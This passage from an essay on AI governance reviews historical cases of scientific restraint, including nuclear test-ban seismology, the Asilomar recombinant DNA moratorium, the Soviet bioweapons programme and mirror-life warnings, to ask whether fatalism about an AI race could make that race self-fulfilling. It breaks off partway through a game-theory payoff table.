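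Six of them wrote that nobody should ever produce the weapon. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building a Super, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote separately, wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. The committee believed nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors.

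President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some of the same reactions, and in November 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb.

Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had been working on such weapons since at least 1948, before the American debate. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This supports the fatalists' claim that unilateral restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme.

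The fatalists' case is weaker on how much the United States would have lost by holding back. Suppose it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then needed 33 months, the time that passed between Truman's order and the American test. It would have had a full hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union, and it would have had many atomic bombs in the meantime. The Soviets might also have taken longer without an American test to show that the weapon was possible.

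Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because the United States never made it. He could have refused, or signed and continued research in secret. But a ban on testing would have required less trust than a ban on research, since tests were much harder to hide.

Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during World War II. In 1949 he turned down Edward Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb, and the next year he campaigned publicly against it. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe returned to Los Alamos as a consultant, at first hoping to find that the bomb was impossible. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable, and Bethe helped develop it. In a 1968 interview, he said the Korean War had made him fear a direct conflict with the communists. He had also thought that somebody else would do the work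 if he didn't, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He said this had seemed logical, but he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

He was probably right that the project would have continued without him, though perhaps more slowly, because few theorists were as good. He also became a force for disarmament. In 1958 he led a government panel which concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground nuclear tests down to one or two kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). But his wartime record might have earned him that role even if he had stayed out of the project.

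### Seismology for a treaty that did not exist

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had created public pressure for a test ban. Instruments could detect those tests by their sound, radio waves and debris. A test deep underground released no debris, so monitors would have to rely on seismic waves, and seismologists knew little about the waves from underground explosions. When negotiators took up the problem in 1958, only one such test had taken place, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada called Rainier. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, Richards and Zavales (1996) describe seismology as a small field whose paper records rarely left the institutions that owned them. American seismologists received only about $0.7 million a year in national funding.

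That July, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts, which was to decide whether a ban could be monitored. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan.

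The agreement soon ran into trouble. In January 1959 American officials announced that new tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, so Penney's network would reliably detect only explosions above about 20 kilotons. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Opponents of a ban could argue that the Soviets would cheat without being detected.

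The American government responded by paying for more research. A panel led by Lloyd Berkner proposed about $18 million a year for better instruments and basic seismology, and another $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. In September 1959 the Defense Department started Project Vela, whose underground branch was called Vela Uniform. Bates, who worked on it, described it in *Vela Uniform* (1962) as the first full national effort to develop a specific technology for arms control, and reported that spending grew from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next. By 1970 the United States had spent $202 million on seismology for this purpose, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

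Part of the money went to the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which gave seismologists in many countries the same instruments. It had 75 stations by 1964 and 120 at its peak, according to *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020). The Soviet bloc, China and France did not take part. The network's earthquake records also helped geologists establish that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates.

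A seismologist in 1959 could reasonably have doubted that a comprehensive test ban would ever happen. Her work would still have been useful, because the United States wanted to know about Soviet tests with or without a treaty, and other scientists wanted the earthquake data. Vela shows that it can be too pessimistic to assume, as in the earlier example about choosing projects, that verification tools are worth nothing without an agreement.

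### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's. Seismologists first have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. They then use the arrival times of P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, to calculate the event's location and depth. An event more than 30 kilometres down is an earthquake, because nobody can bury a bomb that deep. Seismologists can also rule out an explosion for most events under the open sea, since an explosion there would send sound through the water. A 1983 study found that location and depth were enough to identify 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes.

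The remaining 10% are harder. In 1958 the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move down at some stations. But the first movement was often so faint that background noise hid it.

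In the early 1960s seismologists found a better method, which compares two types of wave. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along the outside. An explosion produces much weaker surface waves than a shallow earthquake with equally strong body waves. Seismologists give each type its own magnitude, and each extra unit means waves ten times as large. In data from Nevada, the surface-wave magnitude of explosions was about 0.8 lower than that of earthquakes with the same body-wave magnitude, which means the explosions' surface waves were about a sixth as large. Combined with location and depth, this comparison identified every event of magnitude 4.5 or more in the 1983 study.

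Estimating the size of an explosion was another problem. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts thought meant about 19 kilotons. Richards and Zavales compare the formula behind that estimate with later measurements, where *m* is magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

| Basis | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate around 1960 | *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | 19 kilotons |
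| Nevada, published in 1981 | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, published in 1992 | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 2.5 kilotons |

The Soviet Union accepted the limit but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Neither side knew that the limit would have been about four times stricter at the future Soviet site than in Nevada.

Other early estimates were also too gloomy. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Hiding a test in a cavity proved difficult. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a small trial explosion, and by 1965 they had spent more than the $3.2 million budgeted without starting to build it.

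### Why better detection was not enough

The negotiators argued for years over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit on Soviet territory. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By the end of 1962 the Americans would accept eight to ten and the Soviets two or three. Three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference had suggested placing sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", in each country, and Soviet negotiators took up the idea. The Americans thought seven boxes in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three.

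In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a comprehensive test ban and agreed on a treaty banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Kennedy also had too little support in the Senate for a comprehensive ban. The American military backed even the limited treaty only on condition that extensive underground testing continued. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

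Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. No comprehensive ban followed soon afterwards, which suggests that poor detection hadn't been the main obstacle. The superpowers still wanted to test new designs. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify that treaty until 1990.

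Scientists sometimes moved faster than their governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. The Forum on Physics and Society (1986) reported that the first instruments were running in Kazakhstan by July, less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet site. The Soviet government had never allowed foreigners to monitor its nuclear weapons activities on its own soil. The American group paid its share entirely from private donations.

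The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, after the Cold War had ended. Its monitoring system is planned to have 170 seismic stations, and in 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which yielded less than a kiloton. Without the earlier research, the negotiators would have had far less to offer governments that feared cheating. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Most countries have stopped testing anyway, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea announced nuclear tests.

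Political leaders decided when to limit nuclear testing, as the fatalist says. But leaders can take an opportunity to limit testing only if the tools for doing so are ready, and those tools took decades to develop.

### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott. In the text published by the American Physical Society, signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that researchers who took part would lend their institutions' names to a dubious programme and help it win support in Congress.

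By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included 57% of the professors in the top 20 American physics departments, as OPN reported that September. Physicists more widely had similar doubts about the programme. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 62% opposed deploying such a system and 23% supported it. They also expected the Soviets to find effective countermeasures, by 83% to 11%. Here the belief that the rival would respond was a reason not to race. The Soviet Union expanded its own research on missile defence, but it also planned countermeasures that would cost much less than a shield.

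The boycott had little chance of depriving SDI of researchers. SDI's research office had received about 3,000 inquiries after it began recruiting academics in 1985. Simon Worden, an SDI official, told Physics Today that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed, and that very little of the work was basic research. The poll also found that physicists supported basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%, so many opponents of the system would not have wanted everyone to refuse the money.

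The boycott was more promising as a message to Congress. Vera Kistiakowsky, a physicist at MIT, warned in the Forum on Physics and Society newsletter that officials would present university research as academic support for SDI. The presidents of MIT and Caltech also objected to that inference. Thousands of signatures against the programme made it much harder to claim that scientists supported it. Congress gave SDI less than the administration requested, although its budget still grew considerably. Lawmakers also had technical reports and large budget deficits to consider, so it is impossible to say how much the pledge contributed. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the American Physical Society's 1987 study of laser and particle-beam weapons questioned several of the programme's basic assumptions.

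Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. Signatories also took a risk, because a senior Pentagon official had told senators that he was not particularly interested in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

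The United States never deployed Reagan's shield, and in 1993 the Clinton administration ended SDI in its original form. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the most ambitious weapons were still far from ready. Either of these would probably have ended the programme without a boycott.

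## Biologists who paused, and those who did not

Szilard won general support for secrecy only when France was falling. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments in peacetime, over a danger that nobody had demonstrated. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

### A moratorium by letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus. At a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, his student Janet Mertz described the project, including the idea of putting the combined DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked at the laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg postponed the *E.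 coli* experiment that autumn and never returned to it. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote the rules for such work.

Berg's restraint didn't stop others. In 1972 biologists discovered that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer soon used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Time's *Doomsday* reported that other scientists asked for plasmids, and that some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Anyone who believed in replaceability would have expected this, but Berg was "really shocked" and asked everybody to stop.

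*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. The letter also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. It acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer, the people best placed to do the experiments, both signed the letter and deferred them.

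Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infections in Britain, wished the appeal had been less pompous. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium. But the moratorium relied on trust, so we can say only that no violation came to light.

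### The rules that ended the pause

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict rules. Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that government would be involved in the decisions. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The organisers stayed up drafting a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

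The final version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, allowed most experiments to go ahead under one of four levels of containment:

- **Minimal risk:** laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, and prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk:** also restricted access, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray.
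- **Moderate risk:** also gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
- **High risk:** also airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and bacteria that have passed rigorous tests of their weakness.

Scientists still had to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, or with cultures of more than 10 litres that could make something harmful. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

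### A bacterium that could not live outside

The rules gave researchers a reason to use weaker bacteria, since those who could show that their bacteria would die outside the laboratory might not need such elaborate facilities. The NIH guidelines of 1976 set three levels of biological containment, and at the middle level only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside. At that rate, if someone spilled 10 millilitres of a culture with a billion bacteria per millilitre, about 100 would survive.

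Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that Curtiss had volunteered at Asilomar to engineer such a bacterium. His main idea was to stop *E. coli* from making diaminopimelic acid, an ingredient of its cell wall. Researchers could supply the ingredient in the laboratory, but elsewhere a growing cell would burst. His later patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, explains that the first strain still grew without the added ingredient and survived a journey through a rat's intestine. Curtiss then deleted a gene that the bacterium needed to make the ingredient, since a deleted gene can't mutate back. Even then the cells could survive in some conditions by making a protective slime, so he had to block that too.

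The finished strain, χ1776, also needed a supply of thymine or thymidine, a building block of DNA, and was very sensitive to bile. Curtiss used deletions or two separate mutations for each weakness where possible. If, hypothetically, one cell in 10 million reversed a particular mutation, only one in 100 trillion would reverse two independent ones.

Wells, Johnson and Kan (1978), in *Inability of debilitated Escherichia coli χ1776 to colonise germ-free rodents*, gave the strain its best chance of surviving by feeding it to rats and mice that had underdeveloped immune systems and no gut bacteria to compete with it. They could not recover a living cell at any time up to two months later. Hunter, Ellwood and Atkinson (1978), in *Bile salt sensitivity of Escherichia coli χ1776*, found that the strain's sensitivity to bile could vary, so one of its safeguards was less dependable than it had seemed.

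A biologist who assumed in 1973 that nobody would ever restrict this research would have seen little reason to spend a year crippling a bacterium. The strain was also hard to grow, so in AI safety terms it had a high alignment tax. Laboratories accepted this because the strain let them do experiments that the rules otherwise made difficult. At the end of 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules for ordinary laboratory *E. coli*, which Curtiss himself now considered harmless. Researchers eventually went back to strains that were easier to work with, according to *Safety by design*. But the method survived, and *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* describes later microbes that depend on supplied nutrients and escape too rarely for some experiments to detect.

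### Why the pause held

Recombinant DNA research was such a small field in 1974 that most of its leading figures could fit into the chapel at Asilomar. They read one another's papers and judged one another's grant applications. A scientist who broke the moratorium could not publish the result without revealing the violation.

Most of these scientists also depended on the same funder, the NIH. It paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the later guidelines. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that private companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily.

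The pause also required little sacrifice. It lasted seven months and covered only two types of experiment, so laboratories could do other work in the meantime. Nobody had a product to withdraw, though commercial interest was growing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A request to stop might have met more resistance two years later. Rules didn't necessarily hurt business, however. Scheffler argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that local regulation around Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate there.

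The scientists were also lucky that experience showed the danger was much smaller than they had feared, so they could loosen the rules just as companies began to want the technology. If the experiments had proved dangerous, biologists would have had to maintain strict limits for decades against growing commercial pressure, and Asilomar doesn't show whether they could have done so.

### Missing people and a missing subject

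Berg chose the participants himself. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate their field wisely without the public. The participants never formally discussed it. Group member Jonathan King said sending a single critic to face 150 scientists would have been "a set-up", according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). The public got involved afterwards anyway, as residents of towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over the research and members of Congress drafted bills to control it. None of the bills became law.

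The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. A working group at the conference had written that military use was perhaps the greatest danger, and wanted an international treaty to prohibit it. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, agreed in his opening remarks that the technology might be extremely potent for biological warfare, but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. The final statement left out the proposed treaty. Leaving out the public had already made the rules less legitimate, and since they didn't cover weapons, they also didn't address the people most likely to cause harm on purpose.

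### A treaty without inspectors

At the end of the conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then the Soviet government had already begun FERMENT, a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA.

The Soviet Union had promised not to do this. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, influenced partly by the biologist Matthew Meselson, a friend of Henry Kissinger. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force a month after Asilomar. It bans its parties, now 188 countries, from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no way to verify that they comply. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons with much the same equipment, and a dangerous experiment can fit into one room.

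The Soviet programme expanded after the treaty and came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Meselson was among those who at first found this plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

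This is strong evidence for the fatalist. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, helped to administer it, and broke it for almost two decades. The United States had already disarmed, so the Soviets were not just responding to an American programme, though they may have thought they were. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after he moved to the United States that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, neither government could prove that it was complying or detect whether the other was cheating.

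The case is weaker evidence against agreements that governments can check. Hidden work on AI algorithms resembles secret biological research, but the largest data centres are much easier to find than a germ laboratory. The United States also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because it kept its nuclear weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall note that there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another since 1975. A country that stopped developing AI while a rival cheated might lose much more.

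### Gene-edited babies

In March 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals against creating babies with edited genes. A method called CRISPR–Cas9 had made it much easier to alter an embryo's DNA, and any children born from such embryos could pass the changes on to their descendants. Berg and Baltimore signed one of the appeals. *Trust in Science* observes that the sequence of events resembled that of the 1970s, with private discussions, a published letter and then a larger conference. That December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create such babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

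In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the children from their father's infection. A third child was born later. A few American scientists had known about the project and did not warn the public. The project became public when a journalist found the trial's registration and He released videos about it.

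The norm therefore failed to stop a determined scientist, but the response to his work strengthened the norm. Other scientists condemned He almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China later made the practice a specific crime. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, some with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. In the seven years after He's announcement, nobody else publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited baby.

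The secret birth of a gene-edited baby would be hard to detect, and enthusiasm for editing embryos has returned. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research on it. In November 2026 Wits University reported on a national dialogue in South Africa about whether the practice could ever be acceptable. American rules forbid a related technique, "three-person IVF", which uses genetic material from a second woman. But clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely, according to a STAT investigation that Emma McDonald Kennedy described the same month.

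A single violation could do far more harm in AI than in gene editing. He Jiankui may have harmed three children and their descendants, and other countries had time to respond. If one company breaks an agreement and builds a superintelligence it can't control, there may be no chance to strengthen the rules.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make small molecules of the opposite handedness, and some may become long-lasting medicines because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was among the researchers who hoped to build a whole mirror-image cell.

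In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against building a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect one. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. It would find less to eat, but it could live on nutrients that have no left or right form, and engineers might enable it to digest others. If it escaped, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The group thought building one would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders not pay for such work.

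Adamala and several others gave up their own goal, which most campaigners for restraint don't have to do. The decision was easier because no laboratory was close to success and most of the expected benefits came from mirror molecules, which they could keep studying. They also came to believe that success would be a disaster for everyone, including themselves.

Scientists disagree more about the steps that lead to a mirror cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make it far easier to produce mirror-image medicines, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against stopping research on such molecules. Scientists discussed where to draw the line at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and that year UNESCO's bioethics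 committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. Like the 1974 letter, these appeals depend on funders and colleagues to enforce them, and they have not yet been tested on researchers who are one step from making a mirror cell and want to continue.

### How AI compares

The table gives rough judgements about how each technology stood when people tried to restrain it.

| | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Gene-edited babies | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
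|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Dozens of laboratories | Governments | Many clinics and laboratories | Nobody yet | A few companies |
| Cost | Low | High for a large arsenal | Low | High | Very high |
| Visibility | Low, but scientists published | Low | Low | Moderate | High for data centres, low for algorithms |
| Military value | Unclear at first | Disputed | Little | Little, since it could harm its owner | High |
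| Profit | Distant | Little | Modest | Little | Very large |

AI developers are fewer and more visible than the organisations Berg had to persuade, so regulators could watch them more easily. Control over chips could also give governments some of the influence that grants gave the NIH. This advantage may shrink as algorithms improve.

Profit and military value are the fatalist's best reasons for thinking AI is different. The biologists at Asilomar gave up a few months of interesting work, whereas a frontier developer that paused would give up revenue and perhaps its position in the industry. Governments that want better weapons may also protect developers from restraint. None of the successful cases of restraint combined large immediate profits with a clear military advantage. Biological weapons promised little profit and their military value was disputed, yet the Soviet government was willing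 to cheat to get them.

Whether researchers stop also depends on how they see the danger. The mirror-life researchers stopped because they came to see their goal as worthless. Many AI developers accept that their technology could be catastrophic but expect to make it safe, so each still sees a benefit in building it first. Stronger evidence that nobody can yet control superintelligence would make AI more like mirror life, even if the other factors in the table stayed the same.

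### Restraint that nobody recorded

Asilomar is famous partly because its organisers invited 16 journalists. If nobody else had wanted to do the experiment that Berg abandoned in 1971, there might have been no letter or conference, and few people would remember his decision. Other scientists have presumably dropped dangerous ideas without telling anyone, and those cases are much harder to count than the technologies that people went on to build.

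Suppose scientists think of 100 dangerous projects, quietly drop 30, publicly renounce 10 and carry out 60. A historian who sees only the last two groups will find restraint in 10 cases out of 70, or about 14%, when the true figure is 40%. Such counts can also overstate restraint. Scientists may have dropped some of the 30 because they looked unworkable, and some public renunciations may hide secret programmes, as happened under the Biological Weapons Convention until defectors exposed them.

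Choosing cases by their outcome makes the problem worse. Grace's list of slowed technologies has this weakness, and so would a fatalist's list of weapons that several countries built. A fairer study would use old journals, conference records and rejected grant applications to identify the technologies that experts feared in a particular year, and then find out what happened to each. Rejected applications would be especially useful because they could reveal projects that a funder stopped before outsiders had heard of them.

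## Whether the belief helps to make itself true

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defines the term in his title as a false belief about a situation that leads to new behaviour "which makes the originally false conception come true". His example is an invented bank, the Last National Bank, in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour that it is about to fail makes its depositors rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so within two days it has failed. Predictions about people can change what those people do, whereas a prediction about Halley's comet can't change its orbit. In another of Merton's examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each takes the other's precautions for threats and arms itself in reply, until the war comes and those who predicted it cite it as proof that they were right.

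*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) sets a stricter test. It requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that at least some of the people involved mistake their belief for a mere observation. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. He is also wary of beliefs that only excuse what someone wanted to do anyway. A company that would build AGI for the profits whatever its rivals did may sincerely fear them, but that fear isn't what makes it race.

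Fatalism among safety researchers could help to bring about the race through four steps:

1. Researchers who think nobody can stop the race do less work on stopping it.
2. Without that work, restraint is harder to achieve.
3. Developers and governments take some of their expectations from safety researchers.
4. Developers and governments that expect a race join it or speed up.

If researchers leave work undone because they believe AI competition cannot be stopped, the lack of that work could make competition harder to stop, even if no developer ever listened to a safety researcher. The belief could also have this effect by changing what people expect, whether or not the missing work would have achieved anything.

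### Hopelessness and effort

The best direct evidence that fatalism changes what safety researchers do comes from McLean's interviewees, who remembered that the field considered governance a dead end. Research on other subjects supports the general idea. Merton describes a student who is so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying, and then fails. In *Unstoppable climate change?*, Mayer and Smith (2019) found in survey data from several countries that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it. But people who dislike paying may find it convenient to believe that paying is useless, so a survey can't show which came first.

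Experiments are better at separating the two. Biggs describes one in which psychologists choose a few pupils at random and convince their teacher that these pupils have unusual potential. If those pupils do better than their classmates by the end of the year, the teacher's expectation is the likely reason. A foundation that expects verification research to fail could have a similar effect by giving it little money and no experienced supervisors. When the research then failed, the foundation would think it had been right.

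Whether the missing work made restraint harder is less clear. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development. Some of those tools would probably exist by now if more people had worked on them since 2016, because the seismology used to detect nuclear tests improved greatly once the American government paid for it. But other tools, such as a way to detect hidden work on algorithms, are missing because nobody knows how to make them. And better seismology did not by itself produce a comprehensive test ban.

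A gloomy prediction can also prevent itself, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". If experts warn that a dam will burst and engineers repair it in time, the warning turns out false because people believed it. Whether alarm leads to action seems to depend on what people have to do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One that aroused negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%. None persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. These interventions made people more worried about climate change or more aware of it, which isn't the same as telling them that nobody can stop it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who give their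 signature are also willing to make sacrifices.

### Where governments get their expectations

Experts have influenced governments in both directions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that expert warnings led to rapid political action in 2023. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause and attracted over 30,000 signatures, and the statement on extinction followed in May. In October, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

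The order of events fits their argument, but ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention to AI, and they might have acted without the letters. Some of what they did was also short-lived, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2023 warnings do show that predicting disaster doesn't have to discourage people. They described a danger that governments could still reduce, which a fatalist would deny.

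A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's alignment staff, instead wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the free world's survival would be at stake in a race to AGI against China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that his essay was reportedly influential among American policymakers. Later in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the government's AI plan of July 2025 called winning the race "imperative".

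Aschenbrenner's essay may have helped bring about the policy, but American companies had been warning about China since 2017, and they had more money and more lobbyists than any safety researcher. Officials who already wanted to compete would also have welcomed his argument. To show that fatalism among researchers caused the policy, a historian would need to find officials who changed their minds after hearing researchers say that competition could not be stopped.

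Researchers' modelling assumptions may also affect how companies behave. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) assumes for simplicity that AI companies care only about profit, but warns that treating them this way "can be self-fulfilling". An executive who hears from everyone that companies never give up profit for safety may conclude that nobody expects hers to.

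### When expecting a race is enough to start one

Grace compares several simple two-player games to see whether expectations alone could start a race. Each player has 10 units to lose. In an ordinary arms race, a player can spend 1 unit to build a weapon, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the version closest to AI, if either player builds, there is also a chance *d* of a disaster in which both lose 10 units.

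Suppose *d* is 0.5. Building subtracts 1 unit from a developer's result. If only one developer builds, it also has equal chances of gaining 10 and losing 10, so it loses 1 on average. The other developer loses 10 whether there is a disaster or its rival wins. If both build, each also has an even chance of losing 10, so each loses 6 on average. The table gives one developer's average result.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
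|---|---|---|
| **Developer refrains** | 0 | −10 |
| **Developer builds** | −1 | −6 |

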